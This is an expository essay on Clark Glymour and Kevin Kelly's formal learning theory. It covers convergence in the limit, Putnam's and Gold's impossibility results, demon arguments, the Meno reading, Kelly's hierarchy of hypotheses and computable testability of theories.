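# Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly's formal learning theory of scientific inquiry

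## Before 1989: judging a method by whether it reaches the truth

Formal learning theory is a mathematical approach to the philosophy of science. It treats a scientific method as a rule for turning observations into conjectures, and studies which questions allow such a rule to be certain of reaching the truth. Most twentieth-century philosophers who wrote about evidence had instead asked how strongly a given body of evidence supports a given hypothesis. They called this support confirmation, and the Bayesians among them measured it by probability. From the late 1980s, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the question about methods should come first. They took their tools from computability theory, the part of mathematical logic that studies what a step-by-step procedure can work out, and from two people who had already applied it to learning,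 the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the physicist and computer scientist E. Mark Gold.

### The raven question

In the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. The example contains most of the notions that the theory needs.

A *data stream* is the unending sequence of observations that a method would receive in a given possible world. In one world every raven in the stream is black; in another the third is white; in another the first white raven comes ten-thousandth. A *method* is a rule that takes any finite body of evidence and returns a conjecture or no opinion. *Background knowledge* is the set of possible worlds that the inquirer takes seriously, and the method must succeed in all of them. Here it includes a substantial assumption, stated openly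 in Lin's (2024) *Convergence to the Truth*, that if some ravens are not black, one of them would turn up sooner or later. This excludes worlds in which the non-black ravens stay hidden forever. The stream represents only what the ornithologist would see if the work went on, so the work need not actually continue forever.

A bold method conjectures that all ravens are black as soon as it has a black raven, and switches permanently to "not all" if a nonblack one appears. A sceptical method never goes beyond the evidence. It returns "not all" once a nonblack raven has appeared, and gives no answer until then. Both methods end up with the right answer in every world that contains a nonblack raven. In the world where all ravens are black, the bold method is right from the first bird onwards, but the sceptical method never answers the question.

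The bold method therefore *converges in the limit* in each of these worlds, meaning that after some finite time it gives the right answer forever. A method is *reliable* if it converges to the truth in every world allowed by background knowledge. The sceptical method is not reliable, though it breaks no rule of rational belief. A learning theorist can agree with the sceptic that the next raven might always be white, and object only that the sceptic's caution prevents the method from ever reaching an answer in one of these worlds.

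Nothing signals that the method has converged. As William James put it, "no bell tolls". Nor can anyone say in advance how many ravens will be enough. Suppose the number is a thousand. After a thousand black ravens, the method must answer "all black", in case that is the truth. But raven 1,001 could still be white, and then the answer is wrong. The same argument rules out any other number, so the time of convergence must vary from world to world, with no upper bound.

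Certainty is a stricter standard. Under it, a hypothesis is *verifiable* if some finite evidence settles it whenever it is true, *refutable* if some finite evidence settles it whenever it is false, and *decidable* if both hold. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, while its denial is verifiable but not refutable. Glymour and Kelly later found a demand for certainty in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he would recognise what he was looking for if he did not already know it. In "Thoroughly Modern Meno", their chapter of Earman's *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations* (1992), they turned the question into a proof. Whatever evidence agrees with a universal definition of virtue, there is a possible world in which that evidence is true and the definition is false, so a Socrates who announces the definition as certain will be wrong in that world.

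A method can converge to the truth even when the evidence can never refute a false hypothesis. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample contradicts either hypothesis, because an inquirer can count any birds of the other colour as exceptions. Someone who waits for a contradiction may therefore hold on to the false hypothesis forever. In the Stanford entry's method, the inquirer keeps the current conjecture until more than 70 per cent of the observed swans have the other colour, then switches. Because there are only finitely many exceptions, the true colour's share approaches 100 per cent, and the method eventually settles on the right answer.

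### Peirce and Reichenbach

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defended induction in this way in the late nineteenth century. He imagined an ancient Greek who has watched the tide rise every half-day, predicts that it will do so forever, checks some further tides and provisionally accepts the theory. In a passage that Lin quotes, Peirce justified this acceptance by arguing that the method, if the Greek persists in it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". The word "must" requires the method to succeed in every world that the inquirer has not ruled out, not only in the actual one.

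The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this idea more precise in the 1930s and 1940s. His "straight rule" estimates an outcome's long-run frequency by its frequency so far, so after 60 heads in 100 tosses, the estimate is 0.6. If the relative frequency approaches a fixed limit, the estimates approach the same limit. If there is no limit, there is no right answer to find. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, describes this as a means-ends justification, since the reason for using the rule is that it serves a goal, not that it is rational in itself.

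The standard objection to this defence is that it permits almost anything in the short run. A rule that makes absurd estimates for the first million tosses and then follows the straight rule converges just as surely. Rudolf Carnap, the most prominent advocate of a logic of induction, raised this objection in 1945. Wesley Salmon, who studied the problem at length, concluded that Reichenbach's argument needed to be supplemented with independent norms of inductive rationality.

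Learning theorists have since replied by adding a second goal to convergence. In the raven case, Lin requires that a method never abandon the truth once it has conjectured it. Suppose a method has seen only black ravens and conjectures that not all ravens are black. If all ravens are in fact black, it must at some point switch to "all black", or it will not converge. But a white raven could appear just after the switch, and in that case the method had the truth and abandoned it. The two goals together therefore forbid conjecturing "not all" when no nonblack raven has been seen, at any stage of inquiry, including the first. The reply is good for the raven case, but it depends on a method being able to meet the extra goal, which may not be possible for harder questions.

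### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Carnap hoped to define a function that would give the degree to which any given evidence confirms any given hypothesis. Putnam, a former student of Reichenbach, attacked the project in 1963 in an essay, "'Degree of Confirmation' and Inductive Logic", and in a radio talk. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018) sets out his reasoning in a slightly simplified form.

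Putnam made two demands on Carnap's function. First, it should learn any computable pattern. If a program could generate the observations, then after enough of them the function should always give the correct next observation a probability above one half. Second, the function should itself be computable, since otherwise it would not be an explicit method. No function can meet both demands, because an opponent can choose the data as follows.

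1. Take any computable function that assigns a probability to the next observation, say to the next ball's being red, in the light of the balls so far.
2. Compute the probability that it gives to red for the first ball. If this is above one half, make the first ball some other colour. If not, make it red.
3. Add that ball to the evidence, compute the probability of red for the second ball, and choose the colour in the same way. Carry on without end.
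4. The resulting sequence is computable, because anyone who has a program for the function can write a program for the sequence. Yet the function never once gives the actual next observation a probability above one half.

Logicians call this kind of construction a diagonal argument. A *demon argument* follows the same pattern. It is a proof that no method can succeed, because an imagined opponent can choose the data to defeat whatever a method does.

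Another computable method could learn the sequence that defeats the first. The crudest would just print that sequence. Putnam preferred a general procedure, the hypothetico-deductive method, which lists hypotheses in the order scientists propose them and predicts with the first one that past data have not refuted. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, and it is computable, this procedure will eventually adopt it and keep it. Putnam concluded that the defect lay in Carnap's probabilities, which were meant to yield predictions directly from observations, without using theories.

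That part of the argument is weaker because, as Sterkenburg points out, the hypothetico-deductive procedure is only a template until somebody says which hypotheses will come up and when. Once a program fixes the list, the result is one more computable method, and the same construction yields a sequence it cannot learn. The argument still shows that every computable method, probabilistic or not, fails on some computable sequence that another could learn. The restriction to computable methods is essential. There are no more computable sequences than whole numbers, so a complete list of them exists. No program can produce that list, but a being who could consult it would learn every computable sequence by Putnam's own procedure.

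Carnap replied that no physicist would take seriously a law of the sort Putnam had in mind, such as that the balls in prime-numbered positions are red. He wanted to consider only laws on which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. In the terms used above, this makes the background knowledge smaller, and the demon may then have no permitted sequence to use. Putnam had already argued against such a restriction in his essay: working scientists could discover the prime-number law if it were true, so an adequate account of their methods has to allow for it. Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and Leonid Levin in 1970 instead gave up the second demand, developing a probability function that learns every computable pattern but is not computable in the full sense.

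### Gold's learners

In his 1967 paper "Language Identification in the Limit", Gold applied the same standard of success to language. He defined a language as any set of finite strings of symbols, which are its sentences. The learner receives a *text*, an endless sequence that contains every sentence of the language at least once and nothing else. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language the text comes from. A learner identifies a collection of languages if, for every language in the collection and every text for it, the learner's guesses after some finite time are all the same and all correct.

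The collection of all finite languages is easy to learn. A learner can always guess exactly the sentences seen so far, and once the last new sentence has appeared, the guess is right forever. But if we add a single infinite language, with sentences *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, Gold's theorem implies that no learner can identify the enlarged collection.

The proof uses an imaginary demon who chooses which sentences the learner sees. The demon repeats *s*₁ until the learner guesses the language whose only sentence is *s*₁. It then alternates *s*₁ and *s*₂ until the learner guesses the language consisting of those two, then adds *s*₃, and so on. If the learner never makes the required guess at some stage, the demon repeats that stage's sentences forever, and the learner fails to settle on a finite language despite receiving a complete text for it. If the demon passes through every stage, every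 sentence of the infinite language appears, but the learner fails because it changes its guess infinitely often. The demon can predict the learner's guesses because the learner is a fixed rule that always responds to the same sequence in the same way.

Unlike Putnam's result, this one holds even for learners that no computer could imitate, because the problem is in the evidence. A text includes only sentences of the language, so no text for one of the finite languages inside the infinite one ever contradicts the infinite one. Gold also considered an *informant*, which presents every string and labels it as a sentence or not. With an informant, the enlarged collection is learnable, because the learner can guess the infinite language until a label contradicts it, and from then on guess the set of strings labelled as sentences so far.

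Many cognitive scientists took the theorem to show that children, who seem to get little correction, must be born with knowledge that narrows down the possible grammars. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, defends the mathematics against several misreadings but rejects this use of it. The theorem depends on how the languages in the collection overlap, not on how complicated any one of them is, and it covers learners with every sort of bias or memory. But Gold's standard is a poor model of how children learn. Gold required success on every logically possible text, however bizarre, and set no time limit. Children need to succeed only in normal surroundings, and they do so within a few years, after hearing about 4,280,000 sentences by one estimate Johnson cites. This objection applies only to the theorem's use in psychology. The theorem still establishes what anyone can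 find out from a given kind of evidence, which is how Glymour and Kelly would use such results.

### Glymour before the programme

Glymour, born in 1942, earned his doctorate under Salmon at Indiana University and founded the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon. He and Kelly wrote *Discovering Causal Structure* (1987), a book on how to find causes from data, with Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes. By then Glymour was a well-known critic of the view that probability explains scientific reasoning.

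The criticism appeared in a chapter of the book *Theory and Evidence*. There Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised what philosophers now call the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known for more than half a century. Physicists found the argument very strong. On the Bayesian account, evidence *e* confirms a theory *T* when the probability of *T* given *e* is higher than the probability of *T* alone. Bayes' rule says that

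P(*T* given *e*) = P(*T*) × P(*e* given *T*) / P(*e*).

If everyone is already certain of *e*, then P(*e*) and P(*e* given *T*) both equal 1 and the probability of *T* does not change, so old evidence could never support a new theory. One Bayesian reply is to use the degree of belief that a scientist would have had in *e* before learning it. Glymour answered that there was no single moment when scientists learned of Mercury's anomaly. Leverrier calculated it in the middle of the nineteenth century, Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890, and Doolittle confirmed that value by a different method in 1912. Another reply is that scientists newly learn the logical link between theory and evidence. Glymour thought this close to right, but took it to show that evidence supports a theory because of that link, and that the degrees of belief are a by-product.

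The same chapter discusses a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who had proved that, under certain assumptions, a Bayesian will be almost certain of coming to believe the true hypothesis as data accumulate. Glymour observed that this certainty is itself one of the Bayesian's degrees of belief. The theorem describes what Bayesians expect of themselves, and Glymour called it "hardly grounds for conversion". The bold method in the raven case, by contrast, is guaranteed to reach the truth in every world the background knowledge allows, however improbable anyone thinks that world is.

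Glymour conceded that none of these arguments was decisive. His remedy in *Theory and Evidence* was still a theory of confirmation, in which scientists use some hypotheses of a theory to deduce instances of other hypotheses in it from their evidence. Glymour turned to Putnam and Gold's question only at the end of the decade, with Kelly.

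## 1989 to 1992: which theories can be learned from observation

Convergent realists in the philosophy of science hold that inquiry leads to the truth in the long run. On one version of this view, science will eventually answer every clear question. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Kelly and Glymour (1989) worked out when any method could do this. They treated a clear question as a sentence of a formal language, to be judged true or false, and studied increasingly rich languages to find where success becomes impossible. Kelly had begun this work in *Theory Discovery and the Hypothesis Language* (1988), which proved twelve theorems comparing languages under four criteria of success.

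### The set-up

The inquirer faces an unknown *structure*, a finite or countably infinite collection of objects with certain properties and relations. The data stream consists only of singular facts, such as "object 1 is a raven", "object 1 is not white" and "object 2 is older than object 1", and every such fact eventually appears. In a convenient version from Terwijn's *Learning and Computing in the Limit* (2002), the facts arrive in batches, so that after each batch the stream contains every singular fact about the objects named so far. One object may have several names. After each batch the method conjectures a theory, meaning a set of sentences. The inquirer has no background knowledge beyond the vocabulary, so the method has to succeed in every possible structure.

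Kelly and Glymour defined two standards of success, named after the order of the words "exists" and "all" in their definitions:

- *EA convergence*: there exists a time after which, for all sentences of the language, the method's theory includes the sentence if it is true and omits it if it is false.
- *AE convergence*: for all sentences of the language, there exists a time after which the theory includes the sentence if it is true and omits it if it is false.

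Under AE convergence, the time of convergence may differ from sentence to sentence, with no upper limit. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy until the boy "recollects" Pythagoras's theorem. Socrates could presumably do the same for any other theorem of geometry, but there need not be a day on which the boy knows all of geometry. A method that meets the EA standard also meets the AE standard, but not vice versa. Glymour and Kelly explain the main results in plain words in "Thoroughly Modern Meno", their chapter in Earman:

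| Sentences the method must get right | EA | AE |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences with one-place predicates only, without identity | possible | possible |
| Universal sentences, with identity or a predicate for a relation | impossible | possible |
| Sentences with one alternation of "all" and "some", with a predicate for a relation | impossible | impossible |

### Kinds of things and numbers of things

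A one-place predicate, such as "is a raven" or "is black", applies to objects one at a time. Two such predicates divide objects into four kinds: black ravens, other ravens, other black things, and things that are neither. In a language with these two predicates and no symbol for identity, no sentence can distinguish one black raven from two, so which sentences are true depends only on which of the four kinds exist.

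A method can therefore list the kinds seen so far and conjecture whatever would be true if there were no others. After the first object, the list can grow at most three times. Once every kind that exists has appeared, the whole theory is right and stays right, which is EA convergence. The inquirer will not know that this has happened unless all four kinds turn up. With *k* predicates there are 2^*k* kinds and at most 2^*k* − 1 revisions, so the argument works for any finite vocabulary.

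A language with identity can express claims about how many things there are. "There is at most one thing" becomes "for all *x* and *y*, *x* is the same thing as *y*", and a longer sentence of the same form expresses "there are at most *n* things". These sentences are universal, since they contain "all" but not "some", and they are enough to rule out EA convergence.

The demon presents one object under one name after another until the method's theory includes "there is at most one thing". It then adds a second object and waits until the theory includes "there are at most two things", then adds a third, and so on. If the method never accepts the bound at some stage, the demon never adds another object, and the method is wrong forever about a finite world. If the method accepts a bound at every stage, the world contains infinitely many things and every bound is false. The method keeps accepting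 new bounds, so there is no time after which its theory contains only truths. The demon in Gold's theorem uses the same strategy, with sentences in place of objects.

Removing identity does not help if the language has a predicate for a relation, because a relation can also be used to count. The demon can restrict itself to worlds in which, of any two things, one is older than the other. In those worlds, "There is no line of five things, each older than the next" is true exactly when there are fewer than five things, so the demon can proceed as before. The same problem arises for existential sentences, which contain "some" but not "all", because each is the denial of a universal sentence.

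AE convergence is still possible for universal sentences. The method conjectures every universal sentence that holds of the objects observed so far. A true universal sentence is in the theory from the start and stays there. If a sentence is false, some finite set of objects is a counterexample, and the method drops the sentence permanently once those objects have all appeared. Each sentence's status in the theory therefore changes at most once.

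AE convergence allows an inquirer's theory to contain infinitely many falsehoods at every moment, as long as each is eventually dropped. In a world with infinitely many things, for example, an inquirer who has seen a hundred of them will believe that there are at most a hundred, at most a hundred and one, and so on. AE convergence is enough for someone who wants answers to particular questions, but it is less useful to someone who wants to rely on the theory as a whole.

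### All and some together

Even AE convergence fails once the language contains sentences that combine "all" with "some". The demon can prevent convergence using only the sentence "everything bears *R* to something", where *R* could be any relation, such as "dissolves in".

1. The demon presents an object that does not bear *R* to itself, and keeps repeating the facts about it until the method rejects the sentence. If the method never does, the world contains only this object, the sentence is false, and the method has failed.
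2. When the method rejects the sentence, the demon supplies a partner, a new object to which the first bears *R* and which bears *R* to the first. Everything now has a partner. The demon repeats these facts until the method accepts the sentence. If the method never does, the sentence is true and the method has failed.
3. When the method accepts the sentence, the demon introduces another object that bears *R* to nothing seen so far, and the cycle starts again.

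If the cycle never ends, every object eventually gets its partner, so the sentence is true, but the method rejects it infinitely often and so never converges. The demon never has to take back a fact, because an object that has had no partner so far can still get one later. The raven question is easier because a single white raven settles it, whereas no finite set of observations could show that some object has no partner, or that every object has one.

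Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein, who were working on the same problems, later proved a theorem, reported by Terwijn, about single sentences. A method can learn whether a sentence is true exactly when, given the background knowledge, the sentence is equivalent both to one of the form "there are some things such that for all things..." and to one of the form "for all things there are some things such that...". The denial of such a sentence can then also take the "some, then all" form. The inquirer can therefore keep one numbered list of objects, or groups of objects, that might make the sentence true, and another of those that might make its denial true. The inquirer crosses off a candidate whenever a counterexample to it appears, and judges the sentence true or false according to which list's first surviving candidate has the lower number. The list for the correct answer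 has a candidate that is never crossed off, while every candidate on the other list eventually is, so the inquirer eventually reaches the correct answer and keeps it.

The same boundary appears when the goal is to identify a whole structure. In *Learning Families of Algebraic Structures from Informant* (2019), Bazhenov, Fokina and San Mauro proved that a method can identify the structures in a family exactly when "some, then all" sentences, which may here be infinitely long, distinguish them from one another. Some infinite families meet this condition, but no pair of infinite Boolean algebras does.

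### Different data and looser standards

These results depend on what the stream contains. Jaakko Hintikka, in the chapter after theirs in Earman's volume, argued that experiments can establish general facts as well as singular ones, and that philosophers are wrong to suppose otherwise. If that is right, the demon loses this game. When an object without a partner appears, the inquirer can ask whether it bears *R* to nothing, and the demon must answer. The inquirer can accept the sentence at the start and reject it only on a definite yes, changing their mind at most once. More generally, Terwijn shows that an inquirer who gets answers to universal questions can decide with certainty exactly the sentences they could learn in the limit from singular facts. But Hintikka's view requires an explanation of how an experiment can establish a general fact, and that looks like the original problem of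 induction.

In other cases the data stream contains too little information to settle the question. Glymour and Kelly give an example from cosmology. In one universe, space is a three-dimensional sphere that expands so fast that no observer ever receives light from all of it. In a second universe, each point of the sphere is the same point as the one opposite. The two spaces have different overall shapes, but even an immortal observer would receive the same data in both. No method can give two different answers to the same data stream, so the argument doesn't need a demon.

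Relaxing the standard of success helps only in some cases. Under one weaker standard, a method may suspend judgement infinitely often, as long as it is right infinitely often and wrong only finitely often. The demon with the missing partners still wins, because the method must eventually give the right answer at each step.

Approximate truth is more promising, at least when the data are random samples. Osherson and Weinstein (1992), in *On the Automated Discovery of Scientific Theories*, imagined prospectors exploring a strip of coast who suspect that igneous rock lies above any ore near the surface. The hypothesis is approximately true if it is exactly true of an imaginary strip that closely resembles the real one. For a wide class of structures with continuously many points, they describe a procedure that takes random samples and determines, with any required reliability short of certainty,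 whether a sentence is approximately true. The number of samples grows only moderately as the required accuracy and reliability rise. The procedure works for every sentence in which no predicate occurs both with and without a negation, including "Everything bears *R* to something". Every method in the demon's game therefore failed because it had to find the exact truth on any data whatever, not just because the sentence combined "all" and "some".

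### Meno's puzzle and Plato's answer

"Thoroughly Modern Meno" uses these results to reread Plato. When Meno lists several virtues, Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. He wants a single definition that fits all cases of virtue and nothing else. Glymour and Kelly read this as a demand for a sentence of the form "a thing is virtuous if and only if it is...", completed by one or more properties, or their negations, joined by "and". If the only properties are wise and just, there are eight candidates, from "wise" to "neither wise nor just". The evidence consists of examples and non-examples of virtue.

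Glymour and Kelly prove that no one can meet Meno's demand for a reliable signal that the search has succeeded. But if none of the eight definitions is correct, each will eventually meet a counterexample, and Socrates can then announce with certainty that no correct definition exists.

Plato's Socrates gives a different reason for prizing knowledge. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them down. Glymour and Kelly keep the requirement that knowledge should stay but drop the requirement of a signal. Socrates can then succeed by conjecturing the first candidate on his list that has no counterexample so far, a kind of procedure they trace to Francis Bacon. If any candidate is true, he will eventually settle on a true one, though he will never be sure that he has.

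For Glymour and Kelly, knowledge requires more than the existence of a reliable method. Socrates must also be disposed to follow the method, even if the world were different. The positive results therefore show only that one argument against the possibility of knowledge fails. The negative results are stronger, because where no reliable method exists, no improvement in Socrates' character or intelligence would help him.

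Plato answers Meno that the soul knew the truth before birth and that learning is recollection. Glymour and Kelly treat this as a claim about background knowledge and offer two readings. On the first, the correct definition is already in the soul, and examples bring it to mind. On the second, the soul has a complete list of definitions, one for each Form, but has to find out which belongs to the word "virtue". If the list is finite and no two definitions fit exactly the same things, counterexamples will eventually eliminate all but one. Socrates can then be certain that the remaining definition is correct. Background knowledge restores the signal Meno asked for by shrinking the set of possible worlds.

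### Where background knowledge comes from

This seems only to move the problem, since one can ask how Socrates got the prior knowledge he needs in order to learn. If he got it from inquiry in an earlier life, that inquiry needed prior knowledge too. Plato could reply that the soul acquired it in some way other than inquiry.

Glymour and Kelly accept that people often treat the tentative answer to one question as background knowledge for the next, and may later have to withdraw it. In language learning, one cannot solve this problem by choosing a method that assumes as little as possible and so succeeds on the widest range of problems. Any learnable collection that lacks some finite language remains learnable when that language is added. A method whose range cannot be extended must therefore learn every finite language, and by Gold's theorem it then learns no infinite one. Switching methods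 as evidence comes in does not help either, since a rule for switching is itself a method with its own limits. At some point, they write, it is best to "stop preparing to make inquiries and make them".

The theorems are not a sufficient defence against a sceptic who doubts everything. They show that the method will find the truth if the actual world is among those the inquirer takes seriously, but they do not show that it is among them. Some of the assumptions that inquirers need cannot be tested. For example, no observation could reveal that there are white ravens which will stay hidden forever.

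The theory can determine which assumptions would be enough to make a hypothesis learnable. Suppose the inquirer knows that the things that bear *R* to nothing are exactly the red things. "Everything bears *R* to something" is then equivalent to "nothing is red", and a method can learn whether it is true with at most one change of mind. Other knowledge that seems just as substantial doesn't help. In Terwijn's example, an inquirer knows that certain objects stand in a line and wants to know whether one of them comes first. A demon can keep adding earlier objects until the method denies that there is a first one, stop until the method changes its mind, and then resume. No method is therefore guaranteed to converge to the truth.

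### When the facts change with the theory

All of this assumes that the facts stay the same while the inquirer changes theories, which Thomas Kuhn and other philosophers had questioned. In *Getting to the Truth Through Conceptual Revolutions*, Kelly and Glymour (1990) take up the sceptical argument that many drew from this work. Scientific method is supposed to be a way of choosing theories based on evidence. But if a scientific revolution can change what a sentence means, whether it is true and even what counts as observable, a method seems to have nothing fixed to converge to.

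Kelly and Glymour responded in *Inductive inference from theory laden data* (1992) by defining a *relativistic system*, a mathematical description of how truth, grammar and observability may depend on the scientist's conceptual scheme. The scientist tries to find out the status of a sentence, but the choice of scheme may change that status. Suppose a hypothesis is true for anyone who uses scheme A and false for anyone who uses scheme B. A scientist who switches between A and B forever, changing the verdict each time, is always right but never settles on a verdict. Stricter standards would require the truth value, or the scheme itself, to stop changing eventually. The scientist in this example can meet both requirements by staying with A.

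The main theorem of *Inductive inference from theory laden data* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a method to succeed in a given relativistic system. It generalises a result by the computer scientist Dana Angluin about learning a language from its sentences alone. Such learning requires each language to have a finite sample of sentences that do not all belong to any smaller language in the collection. Otherwise, the learner could never safely guess the larger language. Kelly and Glymour also construct a single method that, given the specification of the system, succeeds whenever any method could.

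A relativist may object that nobody can write such a specification without standing outside every conceptual scheme. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the theorem to a real scientific revolution, because the specification is itself very demanding background knowledge. But the sceptical argument still fails, because it was meant to show that no method can be reliable if truth depends on the scheme. A single system in which a method succeeds, such as the one with schemes A and B, is enough to refute that.

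## 1991 to 1996: ranking questions by how hard they are to answer

By 1991 Glymour thought these results should change what philosophers of science study. In "The Hierarchies of Knowledge and the Mathematics of Discovery", published in *Minds and Machines*, he proposed that they stop looking for a relation of confirmation between evidence and theory and instead ask which methods of forming and revising beliefs most reliably lead to the truth. He observed that philosophers had been losing interest in discovery just as Putnam, Gold and their successors were developing a mathematical theory of it.

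The philosopher Brendan Larvor, in *Between History and Logic*, reports Glymour's answer to the worry that nobody lives to see the long run. He argues that a truth nobody can reach in the long run is out of reach in the short run too, because a method that was sure to find the answer by a fixed date could repeat it forever and so converge in the limit. But a method that converges in the limit may not meet any deadline, since it can take any length of time.

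The essay also drew consequences for artificial intelligence. A learning program takes finite data and returns a conjecture, so it counts as a method. A proof that no method can answer a question therefore shows that no one can write a program that is sure to answer it. The positive results bear on the view, held by Popper and most of the Vienna Circle, that there is a logic for evaluating hypotheses but none for inventing them. If a program is bound to arrive at the true theory in every world that background knowledge allows, then there is a logic of discovery for at least that problem. The essay appeared again in 1996 in the first volume of *The Legacy of Alan Turing*, which grew out of a colloquium at Sussex on the fortieth anniversary of Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".

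### The ranking

Kelly fully developed the hierarchy in his book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). The 1989 results were about sentences of a formal language, but in the book a hypothesis is any claim whose truth depends only on the data stream. Such a hypothesis amounts to the set of streams on which it is true. Kelly ranks hypotheses by the strongest kind of success that some method can guarantee.

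| Level | What the method must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable with certainty | announce the right verdict, once and for all | The fifth raven is black |
| Refutable with certainty | announce "false" if and only if the hypothesis is false | All ravens are black |
| Verifiable with certainty | announce "true" if and only if it is true | Some raven is not black |
| Decidable in the limit | settle on the right verdict | Exactly one raven is not black |
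| Verifiable in the limit | settle on "true" if and only if it is true | All but finitely many ravens are black |
| Refutable in the limit | settle on "false" if and only if it is false | Nonblack ravens keep turning up forever |
| Gradually verifiable | return numbers that approach 1 if and only if it is true | The limiting frequency of heads is one half |
| Gradually refutable | return numbers that approach 0 if and only if it is false | The frequency of heads does not approach one half |

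No finite evidence can establish that exactly one raven is nonblack, because another might appear. If every raven is black, no finite evidence can refute the hypothesis either. But a method will always settle on the right verdict eventually if it answers "false" until a nonblack raven appears, "true" until a second one does, and "false" from then on.

"All but finitely many ravens are black" is harder if the inquirer has no background knowledge about exceptions. A method that answers "true" after each black raven and "false" after each nonblack one will settle on "true" exactly when there are finitely many exceptions. No method can do this and also settle on "false" whenever there are infinitely many. The demon presents black ravens until the method returns something other than "false", then presents one white raven, and begins again. If the method eventually returns only "false", every later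 raven is black, so the hypothesis is true and the method is wrong. Otherwise there are infinitely many white ravens, so the hypothesis is false, but the method never settles on "false".

The claim that the limiting frequency of heads is one half is harder still. It means that, for every margin of error, the frequency eventually stays within that margin of one half. A method can return 1 minus the distance between the frequency so far and one half, and these numbers approach 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true. But no method can settle on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. The demon brings the frequency to about 0.6 and holds it there until the method returns something other than "true". It then moves the frequency to 0.51 and waits again, then to 0.501, and so on. If the method ever settles on "true", it is wrong, because the frequency then stays away from one half. Otherwise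 the frequency approaches one half, so the hypothesis is true and the method has failed to settle on "true".

A method also cannot settle on "false" if and only if the hypothesis is false. The demon steers the frequency towards one half until the method returns something other than "false", then supplies heads until the frequency passes 0.6, and repeats.

Each level corresponds to a pattern of "all" and "some" in the hypothesis, as in the languages of the 1989 paper. "All ravens are black" needs only "all". The claim about exceptions has the form "there is some time after which all ravens are black", and the claim about frequency has the form "all, some, all". In 1965, Gold and Putnam had independently found this correspondence for the levels up to the limit. A method decides a hypothesis gradually if its outputs approach 1 when the hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false. Such hypotheses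 have no separate level, because rounding the outputs to the nearest whole number gives a method that decides the hypothesis in the limit.

Background knowledge can move a hypothesis down the ranking. If the inquirer knows that the frequency of heads approaches some limit, the hypothesis that this limit is one half becomes refutable in the limit. A method can start with a margin of 0.1, return "true" and halve the margin whenever the frequency comes within the margin of one half, and otherwise return "false". If the limit is one half, the frequency eventually comes within every margin, so the method returns "true" infinitely often. If the limit is any other value, the frequency eventually stays outside some margin, and the method settles on "false".

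### When a question has an answer that inquiry can find

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose a question has finitely many answers, or as many as there are whole numbers, and exactly one is true in each world the inquirer takes seriously. According to the central theorem, which Kelly proves in his book and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states, some method can settle the question in the limit exactly when each answer is a countable disjunction of refutable claims, meaning a list of such claims joined by "or". A claim is refutable if the data will eventually contradict it when it is false.

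One direction of the proof supplies a method similar to the numbered lists of candidates in Osherson, Stob and Weinstein's theorem. The inquirer puts the refutable claims from all the answers into one list and always conjectures the answer that the first uncontradicted claim belongs to. The data eventually contradict every false claim listed before the first true one, and from then on the method gives the true answer.

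Conversely, suppose that some method settles the question, and let A be one of the answers. Because the method is a fixed rule, "from the tenth observation on, this method always conjectures A" is a claim about the data, and a single conjecture other than A from then on refutes it. A is true exactly when a claim of this form holds for some starting observation. A is therefore a countable disjunction of refutable claims.

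The theorem explains why the inquirer could succeed in the earlier example, where either all but finitely many ravens were white or all but finitely many were black. No evidence can refute "all but finitely many ravens are black", but this claim is equivalent to "at most 0 ravens are white, or at most 1 is, or at most 2 are", and so on, and each of those can be refuted. A fourth white raven, for example, refutes "at most 3". The other answer is equivalent to a similar series of claims about black ravens. Suppose the inquirer lists all these claims in order of the number of exceptions and has seen 100 white ravens and 50 black ones. The first claim not yet refuted is "at most 50 ravens are black", so the inquirer conjectures that all but finitely many are white, and in general this method favors whichever color has been seen more often.

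Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable. The theorem requires falsifiability only of each way the hypothesis might be true, not of the hypothesis itself. If background knowledge also allows both colours to keep turning up forever, the question has a third possible answer, "both do". That answer does not divide into refutable claims, so no method can settle the enlarged question.

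### What a computer can test

So far a method could be any rule, including one that no computer could follow. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) proved that a computer can test some theories whose predictions it cannot work out, so testing a theory does not always require working out its predictions and checking them against the data.

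For example, a theory could number all computer programs and predict that the first observation will be the step at which program 1 halts, the second will be the step at which program 2 halts, and so on, with 0 for any program that never halts. The theory makes one definite prediction for each observation, but no computer can work out all of them, because Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

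A computer can still eventually refute the theory if it is false, without ever rejecting a true theory. If the first observation is 57, the computer runs program 1 for 57 steps and rejects the theory unless the program halts at exactly step 57. If the observation is 0, the computer keeps program 1 running in the background while it checks later observations, and rejects the theory if the program ever halts.

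The computer may reject the theory long after the data have contradicted it. For example, if program 1 halts only after a billion steps, a first observation of 0 already contradicts the theory, but the computer may not reject it until the program halts. This delay violates a common rule of rationality that one should never hold a theory the data contradict.

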